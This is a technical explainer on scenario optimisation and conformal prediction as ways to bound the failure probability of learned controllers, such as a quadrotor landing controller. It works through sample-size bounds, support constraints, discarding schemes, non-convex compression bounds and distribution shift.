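# Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction: guarantees from samples for learned control systems

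## What a guarantee based on samples says about a learned controller

Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction are statistical methods that use samples of a system's behaviour to bound how often it will fail. Scenario optimisation began in robust control, the branch of engineering that deals with partly uncertain systems, while control engineers adopted conformal prediction more recently from statistics and machine learning. Both are useful when a controller contains a neural network or relies on a model fitted to data, and nobody can prove it safe in every case. An engineer might learn that such a controller fails on at most 5 per cent of runs, with at most a one-in-a-million chance that unlucky data have made this figure false.

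### The system, the model and the controller

Suppose a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has to land on a marked pad. Its state x consists of its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Its input u is the thrust and rotation commanded at each moment. The controller is the rule that turns the state into an input. The drone and controller form a closed loop, because each input changes the state and the new state determines the next input.

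The true system is the real drone, together with the air, sensor noise and starting conditions it will meet in use. Rigid-body mechanics describes much of the drone's motion but models the effects of the air poorly, especially close to the ground, where the rotors' downwash changes the lift. *Neural Lander* (2018) was an early attempt to learn this ground effect with a neural network and use the result in a landing controller. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a network adds a correction to the standard equations for the accelerations they leave out. The equations and the correction together make up the learned model.

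The learned model is still an approximation. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) write the true dynamics as the learned model plus an unknown model error, e(x,u), which depends on the state and the input. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) shows how to measure an error of this kind on a real drone by subtracting the acceleration that the equations predict from the acceleration recorded in flight. Training a network on these differences shrinks the error without removing it. *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of aerodynamic drag, a learned correction cut the typical error in predicted acceleration from 0.603 to 0.173 on test trajectories.

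Three tools from control theory recur in this field:

- Model predictive control uses the model to plan a short sequence of inputs, applies the first one, and then plans again from the new state.
- A reachable set contains every state that the system can get to from given starting states under given disturbances.
- A barrier function is positive or zero on the safe states and negative elsewhere, and the controller picks inputs that keep it from falling below zero.

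Each of them can allow for model error. The robustness margin r is the amount of error the engineer designs the controller to withstand.

### The requirement and the violation probability

A rollout is one complete run of the system under a fixed controller, from a sampled start to the end of the task. The guarantee needs a criterion that each rollout either passes or fails. Jiang and Yang (2026) give one for a simulated landing craft in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*. A landing passes only if the position error, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch angle at touchdown all stay within limits and both legs make enough contact. A craft that lands on target but too fast gets the same failing score as one that crashes.

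The violation probability V is the probability that a new rollout fails, given the controller already chosen. It accounts for everything that varies between rollouts, which for Jiang and Yang means the starting state, the disturbances and any randomness in the dynamics or the controller. Because V averages over operating conditions, it can be small even if the controller often fails in a rare condition such as a strong gust. V is also measured per rollout, so a value for twenty-second landings does not apply to hour-long flights.

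Nobody can observe V directly. A success rate from tests only estimates 1 − V, and the estimate is more reliable with more tests. Jiang and Yang point out that 10 successes in 10 landings and 200 in 200 give the same success rate, but the second result is a much stronger reason to trust the controller.

### Two layers of probability

A typical guarantee has the form "with confidence 1 − β, V is at most ε". *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) describes such bounds as having two layers of probability. The risk level ε is the failure rate the engineer will tolerate in future rollouts. The confidence parameter β is the allowed chance that the samples already collected are so unrepresentative that the bound is false.

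For a fixed controller, V is a single unknown number, and the randomness comes from which test rollouts the engineer draws. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of β, which is that if engineers repeated the whole validation many times, the bound would hold in at least a fraction 1 − β of the repetitions. In practice they run it once and cannot tell whether the bound holds in that run.

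When the samples also shape the design, V itself changes from one data set to the next. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021) showed this in *The scenario approach* with an artificial medical example in which they knew the true distribution. They drew 1,000 data sets of 100 patients each. From each set they built a rule that predicts a range for the severity of a disease, then computed exactly how often that rule would miss. The miss rate varied across the 1,000 rules but never exceeded 11 per cent. They calculated that the chance of exceeding 11 per cent was 0.000773 per data set, so they could expect at most one or two cases. In the guarantee's notation, ε is 0.11 and β is 0.000773.

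The most common form of conformal prediction merges the two layers. Its success probability, called marginal coverage, is averaged over random draws of both the calibration data and the new rollout. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also describes a variant with a separate β. This variant gives calibration-conditional coverage, which is a success probability for the calibration set the engineer actually drew.

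### The zero-failure bound

The simplest two-layer guarantee needs only a few lines of algebra. Suppose an engineer fixes a controller, runs N independent rollouts, and sees all of them pass. Each rollout passes with probability 1 − V, so the chance of N passes in a row is (1 − V)^N. If V were larger than ε, this chance would be smaller than (1 − ε)^N. Now choose ε so that

(1 − ε)^N = β, which gives ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

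If all N rollouts pass, V is at most ε = 1 − β^(1/N) with confidence 1 − β. A controller with V above ε has less than a β chance of passing all N rollouts, and if V is at or below ε, the bound is true whatever the rollouts show. The engineer therefore issues a false certificate with probability at most β. This is the zero-failure case of the binomial bound that Dietrich and colleagues give for held-out tests, which also covers tests with some failures.

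To find the number of rollouts for a chosen ε and β, solve the same equation for N and round up:

N ≥ ln(1/β) / −ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.05 and β = 10^-6, the numerator is 13.816 and the denominator 0.0513. The quotient is 269.3, so the engineer needs 270 passes without a failure. Other choices give these numbers:

| Confidence parameter β | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
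| 10^-3 | 135 | 688 | 6,905 |
| 10^-6 | 270 | 1,375 | 13,809 |
| 10^-12 | 539 | 2,750 | 27,618 |

Raising confidence takes far fewer extra rollouts than lowering the risk level ε. Reducing β from 10^-6 to 10^-12 makes a false bound a million times less likely and only doubles the number of rollouts, while cutting ε by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many. The number of samples needed in scenario optimisation has the same logarithmic dependence on β. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, notes that users of scenario optimisation commonly set β as low as 10^-12 and treat the result as a practical certainty.

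The formula also quantifies Jiang and Yang's comparison. At 95 per cent confidence, 10 successful landings in 10 attempts show only that V is below 26 per cent, while 200 in 200 show that it is below 1.5 per cent.

The probability, given the test results, that the controller is worse than ε depends on a prior, a statement of how likely different values of V were before the test. It is therefore not the same as β, which needs no prior. Jiang and Yang use this Bayesian approach. If every value of V is equally likely beforehand, the probability that V exceeds ε after N passes is (1 − ε)^(N+1), which is almost equal to β. A sceptical prior, for example one based on a string of earlier crashes, can give a much higher probability from the same 270 landings.

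The derivation also requires the controller to be fixed before the test. If a team has 20 candidate controllers, each with V just above 5 per cent, and gives each one its own 59 test flights, any single candidate has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record. The chance that at least one of the 20 has a perfect record is about 63 per cent. With 270 flights each, that chance falls below 20 in a million, which is a practical reason for choosing a very small β. Retuning a controller on its failures and running it again on the same recorded conditions is worse, because those conditions are then part of the design and the formula no longer applies.

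### Independence, exchangeability and unknown distributions

The step from 1 − V to (1 − V)^N assumes that the rollouts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Identically distributed means that every rollout comes from the same mix of starts and disturbances. Independent means that, once that mix is fixed, the result of one rollout carries no information about the result of another. The thousands of time steps in an hour-long flight log are not independent samples, because each state follows from the one before. Campi and colleagues suggest cutting a long record into separate episodes at points where the system restarts, or working with forecast errors, which often depend on each other much less than the raw measurements do.

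Conformal prediction works under a weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that reordering the samples does not change their joint distribution. Shafer and Vovk's *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes that i.i.d. samples are always exchangeable and that exchangeable samples all have the same distribution. However, exchangeable samples need not be independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is also exchangeable.

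Suppose half of all days are calm and the drone never fails on them, but it fails in 20 per cent of landings on the other, windy days. V is then 10 per cent over all days. If a team does all its testing on one randomly chosen day, the flights are exchangeable because their order does not matter, but they are not independent because they share the day's weather. On a calm day every landing passes, however many the team tries, and the team would use the zero-failure bound to wrongly certify a V well below 10 per cent. This would happen about half the time. A marginal conformal guarantee would still hold for the next flight on the same day, averaged over the choice of day, but it would not cover a flight on some other day.

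Papers on both methods describe their guarantees as distribution-free. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, define the term narrowly to mean that the engineer can obtain the guarantee without knowing the distribution behind the data. The distribution does not need to have a particular form either. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) lists Gaussian noise and bounded disturbances among the assumptions that the scenario bound does not require. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) states that the engineer can compute a conformal guarantee from sampled trajectories without knowing how the starting states or disturbances are distributed.

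The guarantee holds for any distribution, but the future rollouts must come from the same one as the samples. Campi and colleagues state the premise as "P exists but is not known to the decision-maker", where P is that distribution. If the drone moves from a sheltered field to a ship's deck, P changes, and the old samples do not bound the new failure rate.

### What has to come from the true system

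For the drone, a sample that represents deployment must meet three conditions. The starting states must resemble those in use, so tests that begin from a steady hover above the pad do not cover fast approaches from the side. Disturbances such as wind and sensor noise must occur as often as they do in deployment. The drone in the tests must respond as the real one does to the controller that will fly it.

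Learned controllers make it hard to ensure that calibration and deployment rollouts come from the same distribution. A different controller takes the drone through different states, where the model error may be larger. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that the distribution of rollouts depends on the controller even when only the starting state is random. In their setting, calibration and deployment rollouts share a distribution only if the controller is fixed in advance. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) meets this condition by fixing the learned controller and the solver settings before drawing the test episodes.

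*Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026) illustrates the gap. A network learned to correct a conventional controller's error in wind, using only flights by that controller. It cut the error by 47.9 per cent in simulated wind of 3.9 metres per second, although the training wind had never exceeded 3.0. That is encouraging, but the training data contain no states that the drone visited under the corrected controller, and recording more flights by the conventional controller would not provide samples of how the corrected one behaves.

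In the setting of Paccagnan and colleagues, an engineer can partly avoid this problem by using samples that record only the disturbance, such as a sequence of wind speeds. If the wind does not depend on what the drone does, the engineer can replay the same record against many candidate controllers. But the replay needs equations for the drone's response. If these come from a learned model, V is the failure rate of the model in real wind, which still differs from the drone's own failure rate because of model error.

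### Design, calibrate, test, or insist on the worst case

Engineers disagree about how to use samples. Supporters of scenario optimisation use them to choose the design. Each sampled realisation of the uncertainty, called a scenario, becomes a constraint that the design must satisfy, and the theory then bounds V from the same data. Campi and colleagues consider this a central advantage because no data are used only for testing. Paccagnan and colleagues add that holding samples back can make the design worse. This argument is strongest when samples are scarce. For example, a team that can make only 300 flights and reserves 270 for testing has 30 left to learn from.

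Conformal prediction starts from a finished model or controller. The engineer scores it on a calibration set of samples kept out of training, then uses those scores to find a threshold that a new score has only a small probability of exceeding. For the drone, the score could be the distance from the centre of the pad at touchdown. Lindemann and colleagues favour the method because it is simple to compute and needs no assumptions about how the learned component works, which suits large neural networks.

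A held-out test is simpler still. It counts the failures of a finished design on fresh samples and uses the count to bound V, as in the zero-failure calculation. It works for any controller but does not improve one that fails.

Advocates of worst-case methods do not accept even a small failure probability and want a bound that covers every permitted start and disturbance. Dietrich and colleagues note that model-based reachability analysis can provide one. However, exact verification of a neural network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on all large cases, and Lindemann and colleagues report that the quicker approximate methods are usually conservative. Classical robust control also needs a known limit on the model error across the whole operating range. For learned dynamics that limit is usually unknown, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that estimates of it from data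 are often heuristic and too low. A worst-case proof built on such an estimate can also fail, and unlike a statistical bound it has no ε or β to indicate how often.

Worst-case and probabilistic approaches can also be combined. Calafiore places scenario design between worst-case design and design for a stated failure probability, because it enforces the requirement strictly, but only on the sampled cases. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines them differently. For a vehicle that has to stay in its lane, it verifies the controller from each of 2,000 independently drawn starting states, then uses statistics to bound the probability of safety over the whole starting region.

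## The case for scenario optimisation: choose the design and bound its risk from the same samples

Scenario optimisation starts before there is a finished controller to test. Suppose that for ten time steps of its approach the drone must stay above a minimum height while gusts push it down, and that the engineer wants to use as little total thrust as possible. A linear model describes the vertical motion:

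x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

Here x(t) contains the height and vertical speed, u(t) is the thrust, w(t) is the effect of the wind, and A and B are known matrices. The engineer must fix all ten thrusts before the approach begins. High thrusts waste energy, while low ones leave little safety margin for gusts.

Let θ stand for the design variables and d for their number, which is ten here. Let δ stand for one realisation of the uncertainty, in this case a sequence of ten gusts. The drone meets the requirement if g(θ, δ) ≤ 0, where g is the furthest it drops below the minimum height at any step. The violation probability V(θ) is the probability that g(θ, δ) > 0 for a new gust sequence. The engineer would like to solve this problem:

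minimise the cost of θ, subject to V(θ) ≤ ε.

*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) traces chance-constrained problems like this one to work by Charnes and Cooper in 1959. They are usually very hard to solve exactly. Computing V for a single design means adding up probabilities over all possible gust sequences, and the engineer may not know those probabilities. The set of acceptable designs can also have gaps, even when each separate requirement is simple. Suppose a single number θ must lie within 1 of δ, and δ is either 0 or 3 with equal probability. If the engineer tolerates a failure rate of one half, θ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 or from 2 to 4. With many variables, a solver can get stuck in one such region and miss a better design in another.

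A worst-case design avoids probabilities by enforcing the requirement for every possible δ, which usually creates infinitely many constraints. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) sums up the difficulty as "convex is easy, robust convex is difficult".

The scenario program replaces both formulations with a finite one. The engineer draws N scenarios δ₁, …, δ_N and solves:

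minimise the cost of θ, subject to g(θ, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

For the drone, this is a linear program with ten height constraints per scenario, which standard software solves quickly. The sampled constraints are only some of those in the worst-case problem, so the scenario design's objective value is always at least as good as the worst-case design's.

Tolerating a small probability of violation can greatly lower the objective value. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example in which the design must be at least 1,000,000 under a condition that occurs once in a million draws, and at least 0 otherwise. The lowest objective value is 1,000,000 if the design must work in every case. An engineer who tolerates a violation probability slightly above one in a million can reduce it to 0, but that design fails every time the rare condition occurs.

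### The bound and its assumptions

The engineer still has to know how the design will perform on gusts that were not in the sample. The central result comes from Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, published in 2008. With confidence 1 − β, the scenario design has V at most ε, provided that N satisfies

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, with the sum running from i = 0 to d − 1.

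C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left side is the probability that N independent trials, each failing with probability ε, produce fewer than d failures. If d = 1, only the first term remains and the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which is the zero-failure bound.

For the drone, take ε = 0.05 and β = 10^-6. The sum is 1.009 × 10^-6 with N = 642, just above β, and 0.972 × 10^-6 with N = 643, so the engineer needs 643 gust sequences. With one design variable instead of ten, the engineer would need 270, the same number as in the zero-failure test of a finished controller. The other nine variables therefore add 373 scenarios.

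Campi and colleagues also give a rule that needs no numerical search:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Here it gives 40 × (13.816 + 10) = 952.6, or 953 scenarios, almost 50% more than the exact condition requires. The extra scenarios matter a great deal if each one requires a flight, although they add little work in a fast simulation.

The result rests on three assumptions. First, the scenarios must be independent draws from the distribution that the design will meet in deployment.

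Second, the requirement must be convex in the design variables, so that for any fixed δ, a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. The thrust plan meets this condition because the height at each step is a weighted sum of the thrusts plus a term that depends on the gusts. The requirement need not be convex in δ and can depend on it non-linearly.

Feedback makes convexity harder to achieve. If each thrust equals a gain multiplied by the current state, the state after two steps depends on the square of the gain, so the requirement is generally no longer convex. Campi and colleagues avoid this for linear systems by describing the controller through its response to the disturbance, which makes both the input and the output depend linearly on the design variables. The weights of a typical neural network have no similar change of variables, so choosing them requires a different version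 of the theory.

Third, the scenario program must have exactly one solution. This condition is mostly technical, because if several designs tie for the best objective value, Campi and Garatti pick the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, and the bound still holds. They also assume that some design satisfies all the sampled constraints. If the motors are too weak for one of the sampled gusts, the program has no solution to certify.

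### Support constraints and the mean violation

The proof relies on the fact that only a few scenarios determine the design. A support constraint is a scenario whose removal would change the optimal design. Most of the 643 gust sequences are mild enough that the drone stays well above the minimum height, so removing one of them would not change the design.

A support constraint is always active, meaning that the design only just satisfies it. However, as *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) notes, an active constraint need not be a support constraint. If the two worst gust sequences in the sample are identical, both of their constraints are active, but removing either one does not change the design, because the other remains.

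A convex scenario program has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios it contains. This follows from Helly's theorem: if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of those sets have no point in common.

The theorem applies to the sets of designs that each scenario allows, together with the set of all better designs, meaning those with a lower objective value than the optimum. These sets have no common point, because a common point would be a better design that satisfies every scenario. By the theorem, some group of at most d + 1 of them also has no common point. The group must include the set of better designs, since the scenario sets all contain the optimum. The rest of the group, at most d scenarios, is therefore enough to rule out every better design. Removing any other scenario leaves the optimal value unchanged and,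 because the solution is unique, the design as well.

The average risk now follows from a short argument:

1. Draw N scenarios, compute the design, and then draw one more scenario from the same distribution. Averaged over all the draws, the probability that the design violates the new scenario is the mean of V.
2. Suppose the design does violate it. Solving the program again with all N + 1 scenarios must then give a different design. Taking the new scenario out brings back the old design, so the new scenario is a support constraint of the larger program.
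3. The larger program has at most d support constraints among its N + 1 scenarios.
4. All N + 1 scenarios are draws from the same distribution and their order carries no information. The last one is therefore no more likely to be a support constraint than any other, and its chance of being one is at most d/(N + 1).

The mean violation probability is thus at most d/(N + 1). For the drone this is 10/644, or 1.55 per cent. The certified figure of 5 per cent is higher because it must hold for all but one in a million data sets.

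### From the mean to the exact bound

Calafiore and Campi published the bound on the mean in 2005. Earlier sampling results for linear programs had used Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, which relies on a measure of how flexible a family of constraints is. That measure is often hard to calculate and can be infinite. Counting support constraints avoids this measure and works for every convex program.

However, their first guarantee with a confidence parameter was very weak. They derived it from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its mean. The resulting rule, N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1, makes the number of scenarios proportional to 1/β, so high confidence is impractical.

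Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, applied the method to control problems that are hard to solve in the worst-case sense. Their sharper bound made the sample size grow only with the logarithm of 1/β. Two years later, Campi and Garatti replaced it with the exact result. The drone problem, with d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10^-6, shows how much each step saved:

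| Result | Condition on N | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| Calafiore and Campi, 2005 | N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 | 199,999,999 |
| Calafiore and Campi, 2006 | C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d) ≤ β | 1,396 |
| Campi and Garatti, 2008 | the sum up to d − 1 is at most β | 643 |

The exact result applies to fully supported problems, which have exactly d support constraints with probability one. Campi and Garatti compare two ways of enclosing points in a plane. The strip with the smallest vertical width that contains all the points is fully supported because it has three design variables and is determined by three points. The smallest disk also has three design variables, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter sometimes determine it. With 1,650 points, both shapes contain at least 99 per cent of the distribution with confidence of about 1 − 10^-5, which is exact for the strip and a lower bound for the disk.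 The 2006 formula is uninformative here because its bound on the probability of failure is 48.4, which is greater than 1.

For a fully supported problem, the proof begins with any d of the N scenarios and the design they produce on their own. Let α be the violation probability of that design. These d scenarios are the support constraints of the full program if the other N − d scenarios all satisfy their design, which happens with probability (1 − α)^(N−d). There are C(N, d) possible groups of d scenarios, all equally likely to be the support constraints, and exactly one of them is. Their probabilities therefore add up to one:

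C(N, d) × E[(1 − α)^(N−d)] = 1, for every N ≥ d.

Only one distribution of α satisfies all these equations at once, namely P(α ≤ a) = a^d. It contains no trace of the drone, the wind or the cost function. To find the probability that V exceeds ε, Campi and Garatti restrict the same calculation to values of α above ε:

P(V > ε) = C(N, d) ∫ (1 − a)^(N−d) d a^(d−1) da, with the integral running from ε to 1.

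Repeated integration by parts turns this into the sum in the bound. V has a Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1, whose mean is d/(N + 1).

Other convex problems sometimes have fewer than d support constraints. Campi and Garatti show that having fewer can only lower the probability that V exceeds ε. To prove this, they expand the solution into a ball until it touches d constraints, and where necessary shift the constraints slightly at random to remove coincidences. So the engineer does not need to check whether a problem is fully supported. But the bound can overstate the risk considerably when a problem has far fewer support constraints than variables.

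### What determines the number of scenarios

The bound does not depend on the dimension of the uncertainty. If each scenario is a wind record, records with a thousand entries require no more scenarios than records with ten, as long as the number of design variables stays the same. This is a strong practical argument for the method, because a worst-case calculation often becomes harder with each added uncertain quantity.

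Campi and colleagues make the same point about building a simple model to imitate a complicated simulator. The number of simulator runs depends on how many parameters the simple model has, not on how complex the simulator is. They also design a feedback controller for a linear system subject to a sinusoidal disturbance of random size and phase. The controller has two adjustable parameters, and a third variable bounds the objective, the sum of the squared outputs over 300 steps. With ε = 0.05 and β = 10^-10, the explicit rule gives 1,042 disturbance records.

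The resulting certificate guarantees, with confidence 1 − 10^-10, that at most 5 per cent of disturbances push the cost above the computed bound or the actuator beyond its input limit. Tightening the input limit from 2 to 0.8 and then to 0.2 raised the cost bound from 0.75 to 3.61 and then to 90.94. From these figures, an engineer can see how much a weaker actuator would degrade performance before building anything.

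The number of design variables does matter, and it grows quickly when a controller plans over many steps. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) shows that fewer scenarios are enough when a requirement leaves some directions of the design unconstrained. If the height requirement applied only up to the end of the third step, the last seven thrusts could not affect it. At most three scenarios could then be support constraints, so the engineer would need 374 scenarios instead of 643.

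### Discarding scenarios

A scenario program enforces every sampled constraint, so a single extreme gust can greatly worsen the thrust plan's objective value. Sampling and discarding lets the engineer remove some scenarios after seeing them and solve the program again. In *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Campi and Garatti (2011) show that this improves the objective value but makes the design less reliable, and they bound the loss of reliability. The engineer can measure the improvement by comparing the objective values of the two solutions.

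Let r be the number of discarded scenarios; in this section it does not mean the robustness margin. The 2011 guarantee requires

C(r + d − 1, r) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, where the sum runs from i = 0 to r + d − 1.

The sum now has r extra terms because the final design may fail on r of the samples. The factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose which scenarios to drop. For example, a greedy method can repeatedly drop the scenario whose removal improves the objective most. The final design must violate every dropped scenario, so any that it still satisfies do not count towards r.

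This factor can be very large. Suppose the engineer has 2,000 gust sequences for the ten-thrust plan and keeps ε = 0.05 and β = 10^-6. If the engineer solves the condition numerically, it allows 25 scenarios to be discarded, and the factor is then about 52 million. Dietrich and colleagues quote an explicit formula for the number of discards allowed, but it gives a negative result here, so an engineer relying on it would discard nothing.

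Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, remove the factor by restricting how the engineer discards. Their procedure is a cascade:

1. Solve the program with all N scenarios and find the support constraints.
2. Discard them as a batch of d. If there are fewer than d, fill the batch with other scenarios according to an order fixed in advance.
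3. Solve the program again with the remaining scenarios, and repeat until r scenarios are gone.

The guarantee then requires only that the sum be at most β, and the final design no longer has to violate every discarded scenario. The bound is exact for one class of problems, so it cannot be improved in general for this procedure. The result requires that coincidences such as duplicate active scenarios have probability zero.

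For the drone, the cascade bound would allow the engineer to discard 47 scenarios, which means 40 in batches of ten. Discarding 40 of the 2,000 scenarios raises the certified violation probability from about 1.6 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. In return, the thrust plan has a lower objective value, and the size of the reduction depends entirely on how much the harshest gusts were raising it.

The new bound may improve the design only slightly. In a production-planning example with ten variables, 2,000 scenarios and β = 10^-6, Romao and colleagues compared designs that used the old and new bounds to decide how many scenarios to remove. The new bound brought no improvement for ε up to 0.03, partly because scenarios were removed ten at a time, which left some permitted removals unused. At ε = 0.08 it improved the objective by about 4 per cent. The cascade needed far less computation than the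 greedy method, taking 11 optimisations to remove 100 scenarios instead of 1,101. But the greedy method picks each removal for its effect on the objective, so the cascade does not always give the better design. Cannon (2017) instead selects the retained samples partly at random, which gives tighter confidence bounds than greedy or optimal discarding.

In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) use the cascade bound to show that the mean violation probability is at most (r + d)/(N + 1). For the drone, discarding 40 scenarios raises this bound from 10/2,001 (0.5 per cent) to 50/2,001 (2.5 per cent).

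Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, reaches the same limit by extending the argument about one extra scenario. If the design violates a new scenario, then in the program with N + 1 scenarios the new one must be one of the r discarded or one of the at most d that determine the design. Otherwise the larger program would keep the new scenario and still return the old design, which violates it. The proof requires that removing a scenario outside those two groups leaves the design unchanged, and Calafiore warns that not every method of discarding has this property.

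The engineer should also choose r before looking at the results. Like a team testing several candidate controllers, an engineer who computes designs for r = 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 and keeps the one they like best has five chances of a false certificate. Using β/5 for each value restores the overall confidence and requires few extra samples.

### Samples from the wrong distribution

Calafiore and Campi point out that in the scenario bound, the engineer draws the samples from the same distribution that V uses to measure risk.

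Suppose the engineer must choose one number, the reserve thrust that the drone keeps for gusts. In a sheltered field, the reserve needed on each approach is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 newtons. The engineer records 270 approaches and sets the reserve to the largest value observed, typically about 4.98 newtons. With confidence 1 − 10^-6, this reserve is too small on at most 5 per cent of approaches in that field.

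Now the drone moves to a ship's deck, where the reserve needed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 newtons. The chosen reserve is too small on at least half of all approaches. Recording more approaches in the field does not help, because the reserve can never rise above 5 newtons.

Most of the proof still holds on the deck. If a new gust requires more than the chosen reserve, adding it to the program changes the design, so it is a support constraint. There is still at most one support constraint among the 271 scenarios. Step 4 fails, however, because it assumes the new scenario is no more likely than any other to be that constraint. The new scenario's chance of being the support constraint is 1 in 271 in the field but at least 1 in 2 on the deck.

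The exact proof fails at the corresponding point. The factor (1 − α)^(N−d) assumes that the other scenarios are independent draws from the distribution that defines α. If they come from the field, the final bound holds for V in the field but gives no guarantee for V on the deck. Samples from a learned model cause the same problem.

The bound on the mean needs only exchangeability, so it can still hold when the samples are dependent. The bound with a confidence parameter relies on independence, so it no longer follows if all 643 gust sequences come from one randomly chosen day.

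Sometimes the sampling distribution does not describe real frequencies. In another example, Campi and colleagues design a compensator for a system whose four coefficients depend on two unknown parameters. They draw 5,206 pairs of parameters uniformly from a square and obtain a guarantee with ε = 0.01. The 1 per cent is a share of the square's area. It would apply to the failure rate among real systems only if their parameters were spread evenly over the square, and an engineer who chose the uniform distribution for convenience has no evidence that they are.

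## Scenario guarantees for neural networks and other non-convex designs

A small neural controller for the drone might have twelve inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs. It would have 5,252 adjustable weights, and each weight is a design variable in the convex scenario bound. Certifying a violation probability of 5 per cent would therefore take more than 100,000 gust sequences, and with 1,000 the bound could not rule out a controller that fails every time.

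The convex bound does not cover the network, because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. Without convexity, every sample may be a support constraint, so the engineer has no useful bound on their number before training. The solution is to count the support constraints after training.

### Counting after the design is finished

Campi and Garatti introduced this idea for convex problems in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (2018). The engineer solves the scenario program, counts the support constraints, and then uses that count to compute the bound.

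For the ten-thrust plan with 643 gust sequences and β = 10^-6, the convex theory certifies a violation probability of at most 5 per cent, however many support constraints the solution has. The after-the-fact bound given below certifies 3.8 per cent if the finished plan has three support constraints and 5.9 per cent if it has all ten. The latter is weaker than the convex guarantee because the after-the-fact bound must hold for every possible number of support constraints.

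Garatti and Campi extended the idea in two later papers. *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* (2022) studies the violation probability together with the complexity of the solution, which is roughly the number of samples that determine it. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (2025) shows that the wait-and-judge results also hold without convexity.

*Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) shows with an example why this count is more informative than the number of parameters or the training error. The design is the convex hull of N points drawn in a plane, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. The corners of the hull determine it. If the points are spread evenly over a disc, the number of corners grows only as the cube root of N, and a new point rarely falls outside the hull. If the points all lie on the circle around the disc, every point is a corner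 and a new point falls outside with probability one. The algorithm is the same in both cases and makes no errors on its training points, so only the number of corners indicates that the second design will fail to contain new points.

### Preferent compression

Support constraints alone do not always determine the design. If two worst gust sequences are identical, removing one leaves the design unchanged, so neither is a support constraint, but the engineer still needs one of them to rebuild the design. Campi and Garatti's *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) therefore starts from compression rules, which select a subset of the data that is enough to rebuild the same design.

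The sharpest bounds need one more property, called preference. A rule that selects the subset T from the data set D is preferent if it also selects T from every subset of D that contains T. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) describes this informally as a rule whose choice cannot change when unselected samples are deleted. A rule that picks the sample nearest to the average is not preferent, because deleting other samples can move the average and change the pick.

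Let k be the number of selected samples out of N. With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability V is at most ε, where ε solves

C(N, k) (1 − ε)^(N−k) = (β/N) × Σ C(m, k) (1 − ε)^(m−k), where the sum runs from m = k to N − 1.

If k = N, the bound is simply 1. The number of weights in the network does not appear anywhere.

Paccagnan and Tirlea give a short proof. For a rule that responds to every failed sample, it works as follows:

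1. Let p(k, m) be the probability that the rule, given m samples, selects exactly the first k and produces a design with V above ε. Here ε is the bound for that value of k.
2. Add one more sample. By preference, the rule can select the same k samples only if it selected them before and the new sample left its choice unchanged. That requires the design to pass the new sample, which happens with probability below 1 − ε. So p(k, m + 1) is at most (1 − ε) p(k, m).
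3. For a given m, the rule selects only one subset. There are C(m, k) subsets of size k, all equally likely to be the selected one, so the sum of C(m, k) p(k, m) over all k is at most one.
4. Step 2 limits p(k, N) in terms of p(k, m) for every smaller m. The equation for ε combines these limits so that each m from 0 to N − 1 contributes at most β/N to the probability of a false bound. The total is at most β.

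Multiplying both sides of the equation by Nε^(k+1) makes it easier to use:

Nε × P(exactly k failures) = β × P(more than k failures).

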